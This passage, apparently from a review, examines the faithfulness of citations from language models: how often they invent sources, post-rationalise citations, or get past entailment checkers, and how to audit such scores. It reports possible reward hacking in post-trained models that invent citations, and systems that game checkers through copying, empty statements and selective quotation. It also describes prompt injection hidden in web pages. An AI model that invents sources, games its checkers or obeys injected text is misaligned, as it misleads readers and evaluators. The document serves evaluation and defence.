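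| Models | Question alone | Asked for at least two citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The effect of asking for citations differed by 47.8 points between the two groups. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The post-trained models' rate was about 28 points lower with that prompt than with the one asking for citations, so length alone can't explain the rise.

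Base models seldom cited anything, so their low rate doesn't mean that they were careful. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference between the groups fell to 41.5 points. One of the three was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as the post-trained models' rates did.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked. The model did not check whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs, mainly because that answer had more citations. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%.

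However, the comparison of equal pairs rests on little evidence. The preference model favoured neither answer in 856 of the 904 pairs, probably because neither answer cited anything in most of them. It favoured the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48, so other features may matter too. Developers also didn't use this preference model to train the checkpoints. Its choices show that a crude reward for citations would favour the post-trained answers, but not that such a reward produced them.

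Naboulsi's conclusion about reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, and a model that obeys a request for two citations when it can't look any up will invent some. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise the rate of invented citations most for obscure sources, but the results did not support this.

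The exact rates are uncertain as well. A language model with web search judged most of the citations that databases could not confirm, and Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used for validation. On 150 labelled citations, the whole process caught 78% of the invented sources, and 78% of the citations it flagged as invented were in fact invented. On an earlier sample of 50, database lookups alone matched the human labels only 46% of the time, so even checking whether a source exists can be difficult. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 points.

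### Citations added after the answer

When a source does exist, the model may still have ignored it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if three conditions hold:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

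An entailment check covers only the second condition. A post-rationalised citation fails the third, because the model produces the answer from memory and then looks for a document that seems to match. Suppose one document says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that can name the capital from memory might cite either. If it cites the first, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model took it from the document.

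Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. After it answered, they took a short statement it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for a claim, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

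| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document cited for something else | 55% |

Up to 57% of altered documents attracted a citation in a test designed to produce such citations. The researchers report this figure as the share of citations that were unfaithful, but the experiment doesn't measure that share. The result gives little indication of how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

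Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. When they added four words of the answer to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the model switched its citation to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other datasets. They give the rate for the three Wikipedia-based datasets as roughly one citation in seven, but the pooled counts give 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

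Different citation rules may explain part of the gap between 57% and 14%. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop a passage that supported the claim.

The control run mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another claim. When any citation to the altered document counted, the model seemed to follow the planted words 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited those documents every time even without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen documents it already cited. When only citations for the planted claim counted, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, but they looked for citations attached to the planted statement, which should avoid most of this problem.

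Both experiments show that a model may choose a citation by matching words. They are weaker evidence about citations that are correct but post-rationalised, because the planted words rarely support the whole claim. For example, Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model then cited the summary for the claim that Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. A good entailment checker should reject that citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, because the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, citing one that now contains the claim's words could count as obeying the prompt.

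Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them 3 points more often on one dataset. The experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points.

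van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant one-sentence document or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. Changing the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question itself was the same in both runs. This suggests that the model partly decides whether to cite by noticing that the same name appears in the question and the document.

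Strengthening the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers, so citing and answering seem at least partly separate in this model. The main experiments used a single small model and one-sentence documents, and real sources are much harder to match by name alone.

### Testing whether the model used a source

Researchers can also test use directly. Qi and colleagues developed MIRAGE, which reads the model's internal calculations in two steps:

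1. It compares the model's probabilities at each word of the answer with and without the retrieved documents. A large change means that the word depends on the documents.
2. For each such word, it uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find the words in the documents that influenced it most. The documents containing those words become the citations.

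The researchers tested MIRAGE and TRUE on the same multilingual answers. With its best settings, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than TRUE did after machine translation. But the annotators had labelled whether each document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. High agreement suggests that models usually draw on documents that support their answers. It can't show that MIRAGE is right when a model uses a document that doesn't support its answer, or doesn't use one that does.

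Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test whether a language model used a source by removing text. Their method deletes random sets of sentences from the documents, recalculates the probability of the original statement each time, and then fits a linear model that weights each sentence by its influence. In one example, 32 deletions were enough to identify the two sentences out of 98 that were mainly responsible for an answer about Antarctica. To validate the method, they removed the sentences with the highest weights and measured how far the statement's probability fell.

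Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn the same idea into a reward for choosing citations. Let *r* be the statement, *C* all the text the model received, and *E* the sentences it cites:

- necessity = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)
- sufficiency = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)
- reward = necessity + sufficiency = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

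A citation has high necessity if removing the cited text makes the statement much less likely, and high sufficiency if that text alone keeps the statement likely. If a model gives the statement about Berlin a probability of 0.90 with the encyclopedia article and 0.88 without it, necessity is only 0.02, even though the article fully entails the statement.

Chuang and colleagues sampled ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained a model to prefer such citations. Together, these steps raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of long documents. GPT-4o produced those scores by judging whether the citations supported the statements, so the scores don't show how much better the citations became at indicating which sources the model used.

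A model trained on the reward could learn to prefer longer citations, because the highest-scoring ones tended to be longer. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter, rejected citations with nearby sentences. Average citation length still rose from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens after training.

Removal can also miss a source that the model used. If two passages state the same fact, deleting one hardly changes the statement's probability, because the other remains. ContextCite partly avoids this by deleting many sentences at once, which sometimes removes both.

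### Why use may not matter to a reader

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. A reader who only wants to verify a claim needs the second kind. A historian who remembers a date and then finds a reference for it gives readers good evidence, and so does a model that does the same. On this view, a post-rationalised citation is harmless if it is correct, and citation scores should not depend on how the model found it.

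That argument is a good defence of the score as a measure of support. Wallat and colleagues object that legal and medical documents can be too complex for simple checks, so readers may take a citation as a sign that the model consulted the source. This is a reason to improve the checks, but it doesn't show that a correct citation is worse evidence because the model found it late.

Whether a model used the cited source matters more when someone relies on a score to predict how the model will perform elsewhere. A model may score well on familiar questions by answering from memory and matching the answers to documents. The same model could do badly on questions about recent events or a company's private files, which it can't answer from memory. Knowing which text a model used also helps a developer find the cause of an error. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for text that supports its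 answer may find nothing, but ContextCite can identify the misread sentence.

### False and machine-written pages

A cited page can exist, support the statement and be the text that the model used, yet still be wrong. Wallat and colleagues note that an answer can therefore be false even though its citation is correct. By design, AIS does not assess whether the source is true.

A more accurate checker doesn't help detect errors in the source, because a good one judges a statement only against that source, as Ramprasad and Wallace's GPT-4o-mini prompt nearly always did. A statement that repeats a false page will therefore normally pass. Pham and colleagues add that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, so a model that learns to copy also repeats the source's errors word for word.

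Some false text is planted deliberately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a page, such as an instruction to say that a candidate has dropped out of an election. ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential part of the input more than 95% of the time. A checker might reject an instruction as evidence, but an attacker could avoid this by stating the false claim as a fact.

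Page owners could also try to attract citations. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of an answer to a passage from an unrelated question, Qwen cited the passage for 2% to 11% of claims, depending on the dataset. A page owner wouldn't know a model's exact wording in advance, but could guess it for common questions.

Machine-written pages create the same problem without an attacker. If a language model invents a statistic for a website and an answer engine repeats it, the page still entails the answer. Citing a second page adds little if the second page also came from a model or copied the first. These experiments did not measure how often answer engines cite such pages.

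### Selective quotation

The statement that the drug reduced seizures in a clinical trial is true, and the review entails it, so a strict entailment model should accept it. AIS annotators might reject it, because under their instructions missing important context is a reason to say no.

The checker's input may not include that context. In ALCE, the successful trial could be in the cited passage and the four failures in the next one. The checker then can't take the failures into account, just as it can't account for a retraction in a different chunk.

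SelfCite's reward can make selective quotation worse. Suppose the model has written the statement about the drug and is choosing between two citations, one containing only the sentence about the successful trial and the other also containing the sentence about the four failures. The probabilities below are invented, but they reflect that a model is less likely to write an unqualified positive statement after reading about the failures.

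| Cited text | Probability given only the cited text | Probability given everything else | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trial | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| Successful trial and four failures | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

The first citation scores higher because it omits the failures. Leaving them out of the cited text raises the reward, and so does keeping them in the remaining text, where they make the statement unlikely.

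ALCE's precision formula has a similar bias. If the two sentences are in separate passages and the answer cites both, the passage about the failed trials counts as irrelevant, and precision is 50%. Removing that citation raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 100%. Tuning a system on this score would reward dropping the source that a careful reader most needs to see.

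## Auditing a citation score

Suppose a developer tunes a system and its citation recall rises from 75% to 80%. The citations may now support more statements, but the checker may be accepting more unsupported statements, or the answers may contain more copied or empty sentences. An audit compares answers from before and after the change to find out which of these happened.

### Rescoring with a different checker

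The easiest test is to rescore both sets of answers with a checker that wasn't used in the tuning. If the system has adapted to one checker's mistakes, a checker that doesn't make them should show a smaller gain or none. Pham and colleagues did this for ASC, their reward for supported sentences that a model writes itself. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 accepted more of these sentences after training in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and AlignScore did in 19. AlignScore's result is more convincing because the checker used in training was also a MiniCheck model.

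A second checker doesn't help detect copied or vacuous statements, because even a good checker accepts them. It also misses any error that both checkers make, and recent evidence suggests that shared errors are common.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges:

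effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Judges count separately if their errors are unrelated, but a group that always errs together counts as one judge. The table shows results on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
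| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Stronger judges made fewer errors, but a larger proportion of their errors were shared. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a weaker checker may give a more independent second opinion, although many of its disagreements will be its own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues say the mixed group had the highest majority-vote accuracy, but this is true only on their second dataset.

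*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to citation checking. Nine models from seven families labelled pairs from entailment datasets, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. On MNLI, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote scored 72.0% on MNLI, where the best single model scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on SNLI, where the best single model scored 84.2%. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

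Choosing the best model after seeing the results somewhat overstates its accuracy. About half of the errors that all nine models made on MNLI were wrong "contradiction" labels, and some of these would not matter in citation scoring, which treats contradiction and neutrality alike. Still, neither study gives much reason to expect a panel of checkers to remove the errors of a good single checker.

An auditor who uses a panel of checkers should count each statement once, however many of them judge it. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare preferred with rejected answers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only if they counted every vote as a separate observation.

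### Editing the source

If someone removes the evidence for a statement, the checker should stop accepting it. To test this, an auditor takes a sample of accepted statements, finds the supporting text, edits it and runs the checker again. For the invented statement "The Northfield Bridge opened in 1932", the edits could be:

| Edit to the source | Correct verdict | Likely reason for a wrong verdict |
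|---|---|---|
| Delete every mention of the opening date | 0 | The checker relies on other matching words or on memory |
| Change 1932 to 1937 throughout | 0 | The checker overlooks details |
| Reword the sentence with the date but keep its meaning | 1 | The checker relies on shared wording |
| Delete an unrelated paragraph | 1 | The verdict depends on length or on how the software splits the page |

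The last two edits are controls. Without them, a checker that rejected every edited source would look perfect.

Ramprasad and Wallace altered documents in a similar way to test whether GPT-4o-mini judged claims from memory. Their 3% error rate is the share of cases where the unsupported claim scored higher than the supported one, so it doesn't measure how often the checker would accept an unsupported claim at a fixed cut-off.

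Editing the source also exposes vacuous statements, because the metric still accepts "The Northfield Bridge is a bridge" whatever the auditor deletes. It doesn't expose copying, since deleting the copied sentence changes the verdict as it should. It also doesn't show whether the answer left out a retraction elsewhere on the page.

A person has to confirm that each edit removed all the support for the statement, because a page may give a date twice or imply it. If they can't find any supporting text on the page to edit, they have probably found a false acceptance. The sample also needs to be fairly large, because if the checker still accepts 8 of 100 statements after their evidence is gone, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%. Even a precise result covers only the edits the auditor thought of, and a tuned system may have found other ways to mislead the checker.

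### Testing for empty, copied and missing content

An auditor can apply the vacuity test from Pham and colleagues' reward to finished answers by giving the checker the question in place of the source. This catches a statement that only restates the question, but not one that adds a trivial fact, such as that a bridge is open to vehicles. The test can also wrongly flag answers to yes-or-no questions. If someone asks whether a bridge opened in 1932, a checker that relies on shared words may accept "The bridge opened in 1932" from the question alone.

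Measuring copy share, answer length and refusals can reveal other ways a score may have risen. Pham and colleagues recorded a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 percentage points over the original model, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length. ASC avoided every shortcut in all 20 of its cases, while the three rewards they compared it with did so in only 5 of 60.

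They also measured coverage, or how much of a reference answer each model's answer included. These figures are averages over all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Training | Sentences accepted | Coverage of reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Copy penalty | 90.2% | 31.4% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2% | 45.1% |
| ASC | 90.6% | 46.8% |

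The copy penalty raised the score by 6.7 points while coverage fell by 13.6. Checking coverage alone would have missed the problem with the sentence reward, which increased copying in every setting but left coverage unchanged.

A system can also adapt to these measures, for instance by copying just less than the threshold allows. None of them tests whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, so a sentence of normal length that drops the word "may" from its source would pass them all.

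### Blind human review

Human reviewers can judge directly whether a cited source supports a statement. They should see a shuffled sample of accepted statements from before and after the change, without knowing which version wrote each one or what the checker decided. They should also note copied and empty statements, which a reviewer asked only about support would correctly pass.

A sample of accepted statements shows how many acceptances were wrong, but it can't reveal false rejections. Estimating the false acceptance rate, which is the share of *unsupported* statements that the checker accepts, requires a sample of rejected statements too.

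The checker may change between two measurements. In his study of invented citations, Naboulsi found that his judge, a language model with web search, became less reliable while he was collecting data. He also had 6,852 doubtful citations judged again. For post-trained models asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with an invented source rose from 57.2% under his original procedure to 73.7% after the new judgments, although the answers were the same. An auditor should therefore score the old and new answers at the same time with the same version of the checker, and regularly rerun the checker on a fixed set of hand-labelled statements.

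### Correcting the score for the checker's errors

With human labels for both accepted and rejected statements, an auditor can estimate how far the checker's errors distort the score. Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the checker accepts. The earlier formula for a checker's expected score can then be written as

observed score = sensitivity × true support + false acceptance × (1 − true support)

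Rearranging this gives

true support = (observed score − false acceptance) / (sensitivity − false acceptance)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores produced by language models.

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.15. An observed score of 0.75 then implies true support of (0.75 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 0.80. The developer now optimizes the system against the checker. True support stays the same, but the new unsupported statements pass more often, which raises the false acceptance rate to 0.40.

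| | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| True support | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score from supported statements | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Score from unsupported statements | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| Observed score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Corrected with new error rates | not needed | 0.80 |

The old correction turns a false gain of 5 points into one of 7.

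Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the new answers contain more or fewer supported statements than the labelled answers, as long as the checker's error rates stay the same. Optimization can change those rates, so an auditor has to measure them again on the optimized outputs.

Blind review could also reveal the problem in this example. Before optimization, 4% of accepted statements are unsupported (0.03 out of 0.75), and afterwards 10% are (0.08 out of 0.80). With 300 accepted statements from each version, reviewers would expect to find about 12 and 30 unsupported ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 from each, they would expect 4 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

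The corrected score needs a confidence interval too, because the error rates are estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels bring the interval's width below 0.1. But the corrected score in that example is 0, so their method cuts off the negative half of the interval. For scores between the extremes, 200 labels will usually leave a wider interval.

### Combining human labels with automatic verdicts

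Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the checker's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. A later version, PPI++, calculates

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (automatic score on all statements − automatic score on the sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to be easier or harder than the full set, as judged by the checker. The weight λ depends on how closely the checker's verdicts follow the human labels, and it is near 0 for a useless checker.

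Suppose people label 200 statements and find 79% supported, while the checker accepts 74% of the same statements and 75% of another 5,000. With the error rates from before optimization, λ is about 0.64, so the estimate is 79% + 0.64 × (75% − 74%), or about 79.6%.

The next table gives the widths of 95% confidence intervals for the two versions of the invented system, calculated with standard variance formulas. The calculation assumes that statements are independent and that people label 200 random statements from the version under test.

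| Method | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Correction formula, 200 labels and 5,000 verdicts | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| PPI++, 200 labels and 5,000 verdicts | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In this example, the correction formula is less precise than ignoring the checker. The formula saves work mainly when someone can reuse error rates from earlier labels, but reusing them is unsafe after optimization. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the formula for yes-or-no verdicts.

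*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates why automatic verdicts need human labels. In its example, a system's true accuracy is 73.3%, but a biased automatic rater estimates it at 70%. Collecting more of the rater's verdicts would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied PPI to systems that answer from retrieved documents. The researchers trained small judge models to assess relevance and faithfulness, then combined the models' verdicts with about 150 or more human-labelled examples. On a dataset of human AIS labels, ARES estimated the average rate of unsupported answers to within 2.5 points. The researchers report needing 78% fewer annotations than a baseline that relied on human labels.

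That saving may not carry over to optimized systems. In many of the tests, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built mock systems by mixing correct examples with randomly drawn passages and answers. Random errors are easier to spot than errors that a system has learned to get past the judge. ARES also uses a shared set of labels across systems, which can't correct for a judge that is more lenient towards one system than another.

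Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly shared labels can mislead. He used language models to grade two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
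|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sensitivity minus false acceptance was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every error. PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, but its interval excluded the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity minus false acceptance for each system, along with the difference between systems, and making weaker claims when the number is low or the difference is large. The judge graded exam answers, so these errors may be larger or smaller for citations.

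*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) also applies PPI to search engines, and *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) applies it to a system that cites its sources. Adding automatic verdicts can narrow the confidence interval only modestly. In *The RAT* (2026), which uses a related Bayesian method, adding 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled samples narrowed the interval from 0.094 to 0.080. The paper attributes the small gain to the judge's high rate of false acceptances.

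### What human review costs

Xu and colleagues hired professional annotators to rate 1,200 answers. They ran three rounds of pilot annotation, had three annotators judge each answer independently, and used a team of linguists to check the results. Smaller audits still take many hours. Pham and colleagues' blind comparison of sentences from ASC and the original model required 1,000 judgments, or about 33 hours of work at an assumed two minutes each. At the same speed, three people who each labelled 200 statements would need a combined 20 hours for each version of a system.

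Better statistics can only partly reduce this work. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Optimizing against the checker makes the reduction smaller still. In the invented example, 200 human labels combined with 5,000 automatic verdicts are as informative as about 370 human labels alone before optimization, but only about 260 afterwards.
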